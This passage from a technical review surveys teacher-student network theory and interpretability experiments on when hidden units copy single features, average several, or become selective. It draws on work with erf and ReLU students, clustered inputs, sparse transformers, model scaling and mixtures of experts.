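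The first unit matches the teacher before the others do because its input vector turns faster. Its large output weight strengthens the gradient on that vector, and because the vector is short, a step of a given size turns it through a larger angle. In Wang's example with eight units and D = 32, it initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. Once it has matched the teacher, the remaining error is too small to turn the other units any further.

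The two students compute identical functions before training and converge to identical functions. They learn from exact averages over all possible inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. Therefore, neither more data nor a lower error could determine whether the arrangement is shared or selective.

The output weights of the redundant units go to zero, but their input vectors keep a length of about √D and stay close to their starting direction. These units still fire on half of all inputs, with no effect on the output. A measure based only on firing would therefore include units that the network no longer uses.

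Random or less extreme starting weights need not produce such a complete takeover. Jarvis and colleagues tested a wider range with one teacher unit and two student units, setting the starting output weights to a·cos θ and a·sin θ. One weight is zero at θ = 0, and the two are equal at θ = 45°. They measured the final division of labor by its entropy, which is 0 if one unit does everything and about 0.69 if both contribute equally.

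For both ReLU and erf, the angle θ affected the result most, although the overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered. Unequal output weights led to specialization. The paper's abstract instead attributes specialization to high weight entropy, which would normally mean more equal weights, the opposite of the measured pattern.

### Disentanglement and sparse activity

The experiments with one teacher unit cannot show whether starting weights also affect mixing. Jarvis and colleagues came closer to testing this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and reconstructs the image from them. They trained it on 3DShapes, a set of artificial images of simple objects with known properties such as color, shape and size.

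They multiplied the usual starting weights in the encoder's first layers by a gain g and those in its last layer by 1/g. They varied g from 0.3 to 3, with four random seeds for each value. This multiplies the usual ratio of last-layer weights to earlier weights by 1/g², which is about 11 at g = 0.3 and a quarter at g = 2.

The disentanglement score, which is high when each latent dimension predicts only one property of the image, fell as the gain rose. The reconstruction loss hardly changed. In the examples shown, varying one latent dimension changed one property at g = 0.3 but several at g = 2.

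This supports the idea that networks with similar errors can differ in how much their units mix features. It is weaker evidence that imbalance causes the difference, because several layers receive the gain g and only one receives 1/g. A small gain therefore also shrinks the encoder's initial output, and overall scale could account for part of the effect.

A second test uses a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that re-expresses a network's activity with many units, only a few of which should be active at once. Jarvis and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with 16 latent dimensions on handwritten digits, then trained autoencoders with 2,048 ReLU units on the 16 latent values, with and without the usual penalty on activity. They varied the imbalance by multiplying the decoder's starting weights by a factor and dividing the encoder's by the same factor.

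Larger starting decoder weights made activity much sparser without the penalty but made no visible difference with it, so an explicit penalty can override the starting weights. Jarvis and colleagues measured sparsity as the average number of images, out of 60,000, that a unit responds to, and plotted values between roughly 500 and 2,500. An average of 1,000 could mean that every unit responds to 1,000 images, or that about 3 percent of units respond to half the images and the rest never respond, so the measure alone does not show that individual units became more selective.

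### What the arrangement changes in later training

Two students with the same error can behave differently when they learn a new task. Jarvis and colleagues trained erf students with two hidden units on one single-unit teacher and then on another, with separate output weights for each task. They varied the similarity of the two teachers' weight vectors and measured forgetting, the rise in error on the first task.

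If one unit had learned the first task and the output weights for the second task started equal, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. When the tasks were very different, the spare unit could learn the second without disturbing the first, and when they were very similar, changing the unit that had learned the first task did little damage. Students that shared the first task between both units had no spare unit and forgot more the less similar the tasks were. Large, unequal output weights at the start of the second task could produce this same pattern even in a specialized student, because training then reused the occupied unit. Experiments with handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar curves.

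The difference also affects elastic weight consolidation, a method that reduces forgetting by penalizing changes to weights important for an earlier task. For specialized students, penalty strengths of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ gave low error on both tasks. For shared students, every unit was equally important. A strength of 1 protected the first task but kept the student from learning the second, while 10⁻⁶ let the second overwrite the first.

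### Activation function or starting weights?

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Goldt and colleagues' selective erf students had fixed output weights, with which sharing a feature between units increases the error for erf but not for ReLU. Jarvis and colleagues' counterexample relies on trained output weights, which let erf units share a feature without increasing the error. Goldt and colleagues had already observed such sharing when they trained both layers.

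The two groups also use "specialized" differently. Goldt and colleagues describe the denoising solution, in which each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, as a pattern of specialization. Jarvis and colleagues count several copies of the same teacher unit as a failure to specialize, though each copy is still monosemantic.

The experiments indicate that the activation function and the choice of trainable layers determine which arrangements reach zero error, and that the starting weights help select one of them. With fixed output weights, the activation function determines whether surplus units can share a feature, and when the student and teacher have equal width, it affects how the transition occurs. No one has measured how often each arrangement arises across a broad range of widths and ordinary random starting weights.

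Starting weights can also produce units that really do mix features in networks with units to spare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with enough room to represent every feature separately. Random starting weights can favor the same unit for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified models and observed it in trained ones. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that, for clustered inputs and very small starting weights, each unit's random starting direction determines which cluster it specializes on.

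Once the student has surplus units, the critical data ratio therefore still indicates when the examples contain enough information to distinguish the teacher's units, but no longer how many student units will represent each one. Two students with the same data and the same error can differ in that number, and the variational autoencoder results suggest that they can also differ in how much their units mix features.

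## Students with fewer units than the teacher: copying one feature or averaging several

In the previous sections, units mixed features because the student had too few examples, had not trained long enough or had started from unfavorable weights. Units can also mix features because the student has fewer units than the teacher has features (K < M), which neither more data nor more training can change.

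In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) worked out what a student with fewer units than its teacher should do. Their teacher has M erf units with orthogonal weight vectors and output weights of 1. The student has K erf units and adjusts both its weight vectors and its output weights. Training minimizes the exact expected squared error over Gaussian inputs, which amounts to having unlimited data. Errors in this section omit the factor of one half and are not divided by the number of units, so ignoring one teacher unit adds 1/3, the variance of its output, to the error.

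A student unit copies a teacher unit if it has the same weight vector and output weight. It averages a group of teacher units if it is the best single-unit approximation to their sum.

### The best single unit

Suppose the student has only one unit. At the optimum, its vector lies in the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, so its squared cosines with them add up to 1. The student has to divide this total among the M teacher units.

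Whether a student unit does better by copying one teacher unit or averaging several depends on the Hermite degrees of the activation function's components. A component of degree p contributes in proportion to uᵖ, where u is the cosine between the student unit and a teacher unit. With two teacher units, averaging them equally gives cosines of 0.71 and 0.71, while copying one gives 1 and 0. For the linear component, the contributions add up to 1.41 with averaging and 1 with copying. For the quadratic component, they add up to 1 either way. For the cubic component, they add up to only 0.71 with averaging, so copying is better for cubic and higher components. The linear component accounts for about 95 percent of an erf unit's variance, so averaging is better for erf units.

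Şimşek and colleagues proved this for any M and for several activation functions, including erf, tanh, ReLU and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). At every critical point (a weight setting where the error has zero slope), the single student unit's weight vector has the same cosine with all M teacher vectors, unless the unit contributes nothing. At the optimum this cosine is 1/√M. If the activation function is odd, it can also be −1/√M, with the sign of the output weight reversed.

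For erf, the optimal weight vector is 1/√(2M − 1) times as long as a teacher vector, and the output weight is M. The short vector keeps the unit in the range where erf is nearly linear, and the large output weight restores the scale. The same solution appears in Saad and Solla's symmetric plateau as M identical student units, each with output weight 1. A student with M units eventually leaves this state for a better solution that a single unit cannot represent.

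The error of a unit that averages m teacher units is

L(m) = (2/π)[m·arcsin(1/2) − m²·arcsin(1/(2m))].

When one student unit averages a group of teacher units, the remaining error is 0 for one teacher unit, 0.0232 for two, 0.0406 for three and 0.0568 for four. In large groups, each additional teacher unit adds about 0.0150, the variance of the nonlinear part of one erf unit. The average unit reproduces the linear component of its group exactly but loses nearly all of the nonlinear part.

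These numbers hold only when the output weights are trained. In a soft committee machine with output weights fixed at 1, the best unit pointing equally at two teacher units has an error of 0.060 instead of 0.023.

### One unit does all the averaging

With K > 1 student units, we can divide the teacher units into K groups and assign one student unit to each group. The student unit copies the teacher unit if its group has only one, and otherwise averages the teacher units in the group. Erf is an odd function, so units with orthogonal weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs, and the total error is the sum of the groups' errors.

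Şimşek and colleagues proved that all these copy-average arrangements are critical points for the erf activation function. Each average unit already matches the linear component of its group, so no other student unit can reduce the error by shifting its weight vector slightly toward that group.

Adding a second teacher unit to a group raises L by 0.0232, adding a third raises it by 0.0174 and adding a fourth by 0.0162. Because each addition raises the error less than the one before, moving a teacher unit from a small group to a larger one lowers the total error. Repeating such moves leaves all but one group with a single member, so the best copy-average arrangement has K − 1 student units that each copy one teacher unit and one that averages the remaining M − K + 1. Its error is L(M − K + 1).

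The table compares three arrangements for a student with two units and a teacher with three. The teacher's output has a variance of 1, so the errors are also fractions of the variance.

| Arrangement | Cosines of unit 1 | Cosines of unit 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one average of two | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.023 |
| One average of all three | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | unused | 0.041 |
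| Two copies, third unit ignored | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.333 |

Ignoring a feature is by far the worst choice, because the student then loses the feature's linear component too. The first two arrangements differ by less than two percent of the variance, although only one contains a monosemantic unit.

In a larger example, with K = 4 and M = 10, the optimum has three student units that each copy one teacher unit and a fourth that averages the other seven, for an error of 0.103. Dividing the teacher units more evenly, into two groups of two and two groups of three, would give 0.128. At the optimum, the fourth unit's activation has a correlation of 0.37 with that of each teacher unit it averages and none with the other three. The layer thus contains three units that are as selective as possible and one that represents most of the features, even though all ten features are equally important and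 the data are unlimited. By symmetry, any three of the features can have their own units.

The proportion of monosemantic units is therefore a poor guide to the proportion of features that have their own unit. In this example, 75% of the student's units are monosemantic, but only 30% of the teacher's features have their own unit.

Here the student's hidden layer represents all seven features with a single number, so they can't be told apart, whereas superposition would leave them partly distinguishable. This loss adds little error because the teacher's output depends on the seven features almost entirely through their sum. The error would be larger on a task that required the features separately, and it would also change if the features were rarely active together.

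### What training finds

The proof covers only copy-average arrangements, and others could have a lower error. Şimşek and colleagues therefore trained erf students by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from 20 random starts for each combination of K and M. They found the optimal copy-average arrangement and a second kind of solution, perturbed copies, in which every student unit approximately copies a different teacher unit. The table lists the outcomes for students with 8, 12 and 16 units, and its boundaries are approximate.

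| K/M | Result of training | Solution with the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | Copies and one average, from every start | Copies and one average |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | Either, depending on the start | Copies and one average |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Perturbed copies, from every start | Copies and one average |
| Above 0.75 | Perturbed copies, from every start | Perturbed copies |

Very small students can behave differently. With K = 2 student units and M = 3 teacher units (K/M ≈ 0.67), gradient flow still reached a solution in which one student unit copied a teacher unit, but the other averaged several.

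The error formula roughly explains the boundary at 0.75. Suppose that each of the K copies leans by the same small amount toward every unmatched teacher vector, so that together they supply the missing linear components. For large K, each unmatched teacher unit then adds about 0.0150 + 0.049/K to the error. The first term is the nonlinear part of the unmatched unit, and the second is the error from pulling the copies away from their own teacher units. In a large network, this arrangement and the copy-average arrangement have equal errors at K/M ≈ 0.77, close to the measured value.

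For K = 8 and M = 9, the same estimate gives an error of 0.021, compared with 0.023 for seven copies and one average. Each student unit has a cosine of about 0.99 with its own teacher unit and 0.12 with the unmatched one, so any reasonable threshold would count all eight units as monosemantic. The ninth feature has no unit of its own, but all eight units carry a little of it, so its linear component is present in the output. A survey of single units would probably miss this feature.

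A shortage of units can thus produce either one heavily mixed unit or a slight impurity in every unit. Which one occurs depends partly on training. At ratios between 0.6 and 0.75, gradient flow always ended with nearly pure units, although the arrangement with a strongly polysemantic unit had a lower error.

The curvature of the error explains part of this behavior. When M exceeds K by one, two or three units, the copy-average arrangement is a minimum for small K but a saddle for large K, where the error decreases in at least one direction. Gradient flow then moves on to the perturbed copies. When the teacher is much larger than the student, the copy-average arrangement remains a minimum.

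Şimşek and colleagues also followed individual runs with 64 teacher units and two, four or eight student units. At first all student units approached the single-unit solution, in which each overlaps equally with every teacher unit. Specialization begins from this same unspecialized state when K = M. Then K − 1 of the student units specialized, each on one teacher unit or its opposite, which is equivalent for erf if the output weight also changes sign. The last unit briefly developed negative overlaps with the teacher units that the others had specialized on. These overlaps then shrank to zero, so the unit ended up averaging the remaining teacher units.

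They conjecture that for erf students, K − 1 copies and one average is the best possible arrangement when K/M is below some threshold, which can't be higher than about 0.75. If so, the minimum error of such a student is exactly L(M − K + 1). The evidence is that no run in this range found a better arrangement. The single-unit formula has a smaller gap, because they checked only numerically that the unit has just one possible length.

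For compressing a large network into a smaller one, the results also suggest starting training with every student unit as a copy if the compression is mild, and with K − 1 copies and one average if it is strong.

### ReLU students

For ReLU, the single-unit result still holds, but the argument for several units does not. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so it has a positive mean. Two units with orthogonal weight vectors therefore still affect each other's contribution to the error through their means, so copy-average arrangements are generally not critical points.

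The cost of averaging also grows differently. With F for the average product of two ReLU activations, as before, a single unit that averages m ReLU teacher units has the error

L(m) = m²[F(0) − 2F(1/√m)²] + m[F(1) − F(0)].

This is 0.18 for two teacher units, 0.48 for three and 0.94 for four. Each additional teacher unit adds more than the previous one, the reverse of what happens with erf. The mean of the teacher's output grows in proportion to m, and a single ReLU unit cannot match both this mean and the fluctuations around it. The networks have no constant offset to make up the difference. The reasoning that led to a single averaging unit for erf therefore does not support one for ReLU.

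Gradient flow nevertheless found something similar. With two student units, the lowest-error solution had one unit very close to a single teacher unit and another close to the average of the rest. The second unit also overlapped negatively with the teacher unit the first had copied, and more strongly so as M increased. With four student units, the best solution was a set of perturbed copies for M = 5, and close to three copies and one average for M = 8 and M = 16. With twelve, it was a set of perturbed copies for M = 16 and M = 24, and close to eleven copies and one average for M = 32.

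The solution for ReLU therefore also seems to change from perturbed copies to copies and one average as the teacher grows. The evidence is weaker than for erf because some ReLU runs failed to converge, and Şimşek and colleagues have no formula for the optimal overlaps to check the converged runs against.

### Unmatched features as noise

Physicists in the 1990s called a rule unrealizable if the student could not reproduce it exactly. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre studied a tree committee machine, in which each hidden unit has a separate group of inputs. The weights are +1 or −1, and the teacher has more hidden units than the student. The student does not receive the inputs of the extra teacher units, so together these units have the same effect on the teacher's decision as Gaussian noise.

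At high training temperature, the student learned the teacher units it could match despite this noise. It jumped to a perfect match at a finite data ratio, however many extra units the teacher had. When each teacher unit also received more inputs than the corresponding student unit, the jump depended on the share of those inputs that the student unit received. By Sporre's thresholds, the jump always occurs if student units receive more than about 93 percent of their teacher units' inputs, and never occurs below about 85 percent. In a tree machine, the inputs determine which units correspond, so this transition does not break permutation symmetry.

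A student that never receives the inputs behind the unmatched features gains nothing by averaging features. In a fully connected machine, the student receives all the inputs, so it can learn the linear component of an unmatched feature by shifting its weights toward that feature. This shift changes what the student's units represent.

In *On-line learning of unrealizable tasks*, Scarpetta and Saad (1999) studied fully connected networks of this kind. They extended the equations for online learning to unrealizable tasks and derived a formula for the error that remains after long training when the number of hidden units is large. In the high-temperature theory, Afanah and Rosenow found that a student with half as many ReLU units as the teacher has a higher error plateau before the transition than a student of equal width. Their summed overlaps cannot show whether the smaller student's units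 copy one feature or average several after the transition.

### Activation functions without a linear component

If the linear component of the activation function makes averaging worthwhile, removing it should lead student units to copy single teacher units. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, studied activation functions whose lowest Hermite degree is three or more. They trained each student unit to maximize its correlation with the teacher's output, so the student units did not interact. They proved that if the teacher vectors are orthogonal and the starting overlaps are positive, each student unit converges to the teacher unit it overlaps with most at the start.

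A student with K < M then has no averaging unit. It copies at most K features and leaves out the others. It may copy fewer, since independent units can copy the same teacher unit. With five student units and ten equally likely teacher units, the chance that all five copy different ones is only 30 percent. In simulations, training on the squared error reduced such duplication, because units that represent the same feature repel one another.

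The teacher's features can also differ in importance. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) gave teacher unit number j an output weight proportional to j^(−b), with b greater than 1/2. Their activation functions are even and have no quadratic component, and there are many more inputs than teacher units. They proved that online gradient descent recovers the strongest teacher units one after another, each in a sudden transition. For b = 1, the tenth teacher unit takes about ten times as long to recover as the first.

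A student that is too narrow learns only the first part of this list and leaves the weaker features unrepresented. Each successful unit matches one teacher unit, and the surplus units stay close to zero. The guarantee requires slightly more student units than features to be recovered, by a logarithmic factor. Apart from such factors, the remaining error is proportional to K^(1−2b), so for b = 1, doubling the number of student units halves the error.

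*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports the same exponent for students trained with ADAM on a tanh teacher with 100 units and 200 inputs. The error follows this power law up to a critical student width and rises beyond it. Tanh has a large linear component, so these students could have averaged the weaker features instead of ignoring them. The exponent doesn't show which they did, because the error from each weak feature is proportional to the square of its output weight in both cases. Ignoring a feature leaves its whole variance as error, while averaging leaves mainly the nonlinear part.

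### Correlated features

Correlated teacher vectors make averaging attractive even without a linear component. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu considered M teacher vectors that all have the same positive overlap c with one another, and an activation function with a single Hermite degree p of at least three. The average of all the teacher vectors is always a critical point. They proved that it is a saddle when c is below

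(p − 2)/(M + p − 2)

and a local minimum when c is above it. For a cubic activation function, the threshold is 0.33 with two teacher units, 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. The more features there are, the weaker the correlation that is enough to make a complete mixture stable.

Not every student unit converges to a stable mixture. In simulations with two teacher units, student units began to converge to the average at a slightly higher overlap than the calculated threshold. Above that overlap, they stopped matching individual features. Adding student units would not help, because the units do not interact in this model. Training on the squared error might separate them, but the analysis does not cover it.

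*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) uses the fact that any teacher with a purely quadratic activation function has the same output, apart from a constant, as one with orthogonal vectors and suitable output weights. If the original vectors were correlated, the orthogonal ones generally differ from them, so a narrow student that learns the strongest directions in the output need not match any of the teacher's actual units.

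Similar features can also be hard to learn when the student has enough units. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained students with at least as many units as the teacher. In most cases, the students reached zero error less often when the teacher's weight vectors pointed in similar directions, although these teachers also had different biases and output signs. In a two-unit ReLU model with opposite output signs, the researchers found local minima where both student units align with the same teacher unit, leaving the other teacher unit's feature unrepresented. The range of starting weights that leads to these minima grows as the teacher's vectors become more similar.

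## Measurements of single-unit selectivity in trained networks

Experiments on trained networks can show how often units with aligned weights also fire selectively. Abedsoltan and colleagues measured both properties in networks with 4,096 hidden units, using clustered inputs instead of the pure noise fed to the committee machine.

### Clustered inputs with known features

In the main experiment, each input consists of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster 3, for example, the third number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 are independent random numbers, and only one of them affects the correct output in any given cluster. In cluster 3, the correct output is a nonlinear function of number 28. The last ten numbers never affect the correct output. A unit that represents cluster 3 should therefore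 have most of its weight on numbers 3 and 28.

The students learned from 500,000 examples without cluster labels. For the ReLU students, this was about two examples per input weight. All weights started very small. Training adjusted both layers and gave each hidden unit a bias, which is a constant added to its weighted sum. Soft committee machines have no biases.

The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between a unit's weight vector and the plane of its cluster, which here is spanned by the two matching inputs. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 on input 3 and 1 on input 28. If its other 58 weights are all 0.1, the score is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.9 for an aligned unit. If they are all 0.2, the score is 0.83 and the unit does not count as aligned.

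The firing score is the share of a unit's squared activation that comes from its own cluster. Unlike the alignment score, it takes the unit's bias into account. A ReLU unit with weights of 2 and 1 on the matching inputs and 0 elsewhere has a perfect alignment score of 1. Without a bias, its firing score is 0.28, because it is active on half of the inputs from each of the other 24 clusters. With a bias of −2, it is active on about 3 percent of those inputs, and its firing score rises to 0.75.

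A unit counts as selective in the table if its firing score is above 0.5. Percentages are shares of the active units, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 percent of total importance. A unit's importance is the size of its output weight times the length of its input weight vector. ReGLU and SwiGLU units are gated, which means each multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through ReLU or a smooth variant. Both of a gated unit's weight vectors have to align with the same cluster.

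| Activation | Active units | Aligned | Selective, among aligned | Both, among active | Number with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 400 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 35.5% | 153 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42.3% | 172 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.4% | 103 |

The last two columns are products of the others. ReLU students have the lowest percentage of units with both properties but the largest number of them, an average of 16 per cluster. The percentage is low because they spread their output over nine times as many active units as GELU students do. The products may understate how many units fire selectively, because Abedsoltan and colleagues calculated firing scores only for aligned units.

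Two further experiments used 50 clusters and 40 inputs, 20 to identify the cluster and 20 to determine the output. With so many clusters, neither the centers nor the predictive directions can all be orthogonal. The output depended on one direction per cluster in the first experiment and three in the second.

| Activation | One direction: aligned | selective | both | Three directions: aligned | selective | both |
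|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22.2% | 99.5% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 99.8% | 24.2% |
| GELU | 74.6% | 65.4% | 48.8% | 70.6% | 79.8% | 56.4% |
| ReGLU | 75.3% | 99.2% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SwiGLU | 39.9% | 68.9% | 27.5% | 63.1% | 56.7% | 35.7% |

Nearly all aligned ReLU units are now selective, even though the task involves far more relevant directions than inputs. Crowded directions in the input therefore don't force hidden units to be polysemantic when there are plenty of them. A unit can also more easily count as aligned in the three-direction experiment, because the score measures closeness to a four-dimensional space instead of a plane.

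Chance cannot explain the alignment. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomly rotated each unit's weights, separately within the inputs that identify the cluster and those that determine the output, fewer than one unit in a million reached an alignment score of 0.9. Their baseline for firing is a unit that is equally active on all clusters, which scores 0.02 when there are 50 clusters.

In the one-direction experiment with 50 clusters, SwiGLU students had a lower test error than ReLU students (0.004 versus 0.030), but a much smaller share of their aligned units were selective. The students were trained on between 20,000 and 500,000 examples, but the published scores are only for 500,000, so they cannot show whether alignment or selectivity appears at a critical data ratio.

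### Two theorems about clustered data

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that alignment occurs in a simplified version of the task. The clusters overlap, the output in each one is a cubic Hermite polynomial, and the ReLU units have no biases. Training uses the exact expected error, as if data were unlimited. If the output weights start at zero and the input weights start small enough, every unit's weight vector gets arbitrarily close to the plane of a single cluster in finite time.

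At first the network's output is almost zero, so the units do not influence one another. Each unit turns toward directions that correlate with the correct output. A cluster's contribution to this correlation is proportional to bρ³exp(−b²/2), where b is the component of the unit's direction along the cluster's center and ρ is the component along the cluster's predictive direction. Because of the cube, the correlation is larger when a unit concentrates on one cluster than when it spreads over several, so directions that mix clusters are unstable. Cubic components similarly favored copying over averaging in narrow students.

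A randomly initialized unit is equally likely to align with any cluster. With 25 clusters, 196 units have at least a 99 percent chance of covering every cluster.

The theorem covers only early training. The experiments ran much longer and used several output functions, and at most a quarter of the active ReLU units in them ended up aligned.

It also doesn't guarantee that units fire selectively. The units approach directions with a component of 0.89 along the predictive direction and 0.46 along the center, and half of the units point away from the center. With 25 clusters, a unit pointing toward its center would have a firing score of 0.08, and a unit pointing away would have 0.02. Equal firing on all clusters gives 0.04, so even a perfectly aligned unit is hardly selective at this stage. The selectivity in the trained networks probably comes from later changes, such as negative biases or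 larger weights on the cluster-identifying inputs.

Their second theorem compares how many examples different methods need as the number of clusters, C, grows. For a ReLU network that fits the examples best within a limit on its total weight, on the order of C⁷ examples are enough to bring the error to zero. No fixed power of C is enough for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs, even when they are given the best single set of important directions for all clusters together. Every predictive direction looks equally important when averaged over all clusters, so a single set cannot show which direction matters in which cluster.

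The proof constructs a network of specialized units that approximates the correct outputs, but the best-fitting network may not resemble it. The constructed units come in pairs whose contributions cancel on every cluster other than their own, so both units can still be active on those other clusters. The theorem also does not cover gradient descent. Its guarantee is loose, since 25⁷ is about six billion and the experiment with 25 clusters used 500,000 examples.

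In a separate experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues used the whole hidden layer to recover the clusters. They grouped inputs by how much each unit contributed to the output, then fitted a separate predictor to each group. The error was close to that of predictors fitted with the true clusters, so the pattern across units can carry the cluster structure whether or not individual units are selective.

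### A dense student of a sparse language model

For natural language, an experimenter can use the units of an unusually selective network in place of a list of true features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each layer contains 8,192 ReLU units, but only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output for each token (a word or part of a word).

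The selectivity of these units was tested by having another language model describe each unit from the texts that activated it most strongly. Using only that description, the same model then had to tell ten texts that activated the unit from ten that didn't. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The average accuracy over 100 units was 0.87 for the sparse model and 0.61 for a dense model with 1,024 units per layer and the same prediction error. A dense model with 8,192 units per layer reached only 0.67, so the sparse model's advantage comes mainly from limiting how many units are active at once, rather than from having more units.

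The sparse model's third layer then served as the teacher for a dense student with 1,024 units, one eighth as many as the teacher. The student learned to reproduce the layer's outputs, leaving a normalized error of about 8 percent.

For each teacher unit, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the activation of every student unit over the tokens on which the teacher unit was active. About 20 student units account for 80 percent of the sum of these averages for a typical teacher unit. Conversely, about 150 teacher units account for 80 percent of the sum for a typical student unit. One student unit responded to four teacher units with unrelated roles, including one that promotes words for body parts and another that promotes expressions of time.

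The difference between 20 and 150, which they regard as a sign of superposition, mostly reflects the sizes of the two layers. If 8,192 teacher units are each linked to 20 student units, the 1,024 student units have an average of 160 links each. The links are equally concentrated in both directions, since a unit in either layer is linked on average to about 2 percent of the units in the other. The stronger evidence is that the links are more concentrated than in a random baseline.

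These links are also correlations. Eight teacher units are active at once, so a student unit that responds to one of them will appear linked to those that often accompany it. This may partly explain the finding that teacher units that are often active together have similar sets of student units.

Comparing weights gives more direct evidence of mixing. For each student unit, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the teacher units linked to it, counting stronger links more heavily. The cosine between this average and the student unit's weight vector was typically 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The average therefore accounts for about 36 percent of the squared length of the student unit's vector.

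This student differs sharply from the erf students with fewer units than their teacher. At this ratio, the best arrangement known for an erf student is one averaging unit, with every other unit a pure copy of a teacher unit. Two differences between the tasks may matter. The erf teacher produces a single number, so its student can merge features with little added error, whereas the language model's layer produces 256 numbers. The layer's units are also rarely active, the condition under which superposition appeared in toy models. The study did not include a dense student with 8,192 units, so it does not separate the effect of having too few units from the effect of letting all of them be active.

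### Selectivity and model size

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in independently trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and kept each pair of units whose activations correlated more strongly with each other than with those of any other unit in the opposite model. The language models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the image models had 80 million to 5 billion.

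The number of matched units grew as a power of the total number of units, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has four times as many matched units, so the share of units that are matched falls by 60 percent. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. When the researchers deliberately misaligned the inputs to the two models, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

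Selectivity in language models was measured by whether a unit's output weights singled out a small set of tokens. By this measure, matched units became more selective as models grew, while the selectivity of other units stayed close to zero. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated a unit shared a single visual feature. As models grew, the share of units that passed rose among matched units and fell among the rest, a divergence that an average over all units would hide.

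Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the matching itself, since a unit with rare, distinctive peaks of activity is easier to match than one with diffuse activity. In a further test on labeled data, a matched unit from a model with 6.9 billion parameters distinguished JavaScript functions from those in five other programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.) An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the chance level of 0.06. The researchers chose the matched unit because it appeared selective, so its score shows how selective a unit can be but not how common such units are.

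Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited amount of clean representation. Feature number j has importance j^(−b), with b greater than 1. Its isolation is the ratio of its own variance to all other variance in the unit that represents it best. If the total isolation available is proportional to the number of units K, and making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns, the best isolation for feature j is

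(j₀/j)^b − 1 for j below j₀, and 0 otherwise,

where the cutoff j₀ grows as K^(1/b). With b = 2 and a cutoff of 100, the tenth feature has an isolation of 99 and the fiftieth an isolation of 3. Quadrupling the number of units moves the cutoff to about 200 and raises the tenth feature's isolation to about 400. The important features become cleaner, while a growing number of minor features remain mixed.

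The observed exponents correspond to values of b between about 1.4 and 2, so an independent measurement of b would test the model. The model's outcome resembles that of the wide students that match their teacher's most influential units first and leave the weakest unlearned, except that the limit is the number of units rather than the amount of data. The model describes the best allocation but does not show that training finds it. One family of image models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend, possibly because its training imposes extra constraints on the hidden layers.

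### Mixtures of experts

Many recent language models divide their hidden units into groups called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this design makes single units more selective. They compared 12 models with and without experts on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. For each concept, they selected the unit whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then tried to detect the concept from that unit alone.

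Single units in experts detected the concepts better than single units in dense layers. The difference shrank when the detector could use more units, up to 64. A model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, outperformed a dense model from the same family with 7 billion, so total size does not explain the difference. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time also tended to have better single-unit detectors, although these models differed in other ways.

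The router may account for part of the advantage. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and reported the best expert for each concept. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a detector that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 if half of them do. A high score therefore partly reflects how the router sorts tokens. It also shows only that some unit detects the concept, and that unit may also respond to concepts that weren't tested.

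In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension, but the error was somewhat higher than in the dense network. They call this greater monosemanticity, by which they mean less superposition. They did not test whether features line up with single units. The hidden dimensions have no activation function, so they form no privileged basis.

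As a feature becomes rarer or more important, a small dense network can switch abruptly between not representing it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues found that most of these transitions became gradual in networks with two or three experts. Unlike the specialization transition, these transitions depend on feature statistics and not on the number of examples.

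### Judging units without a list of features

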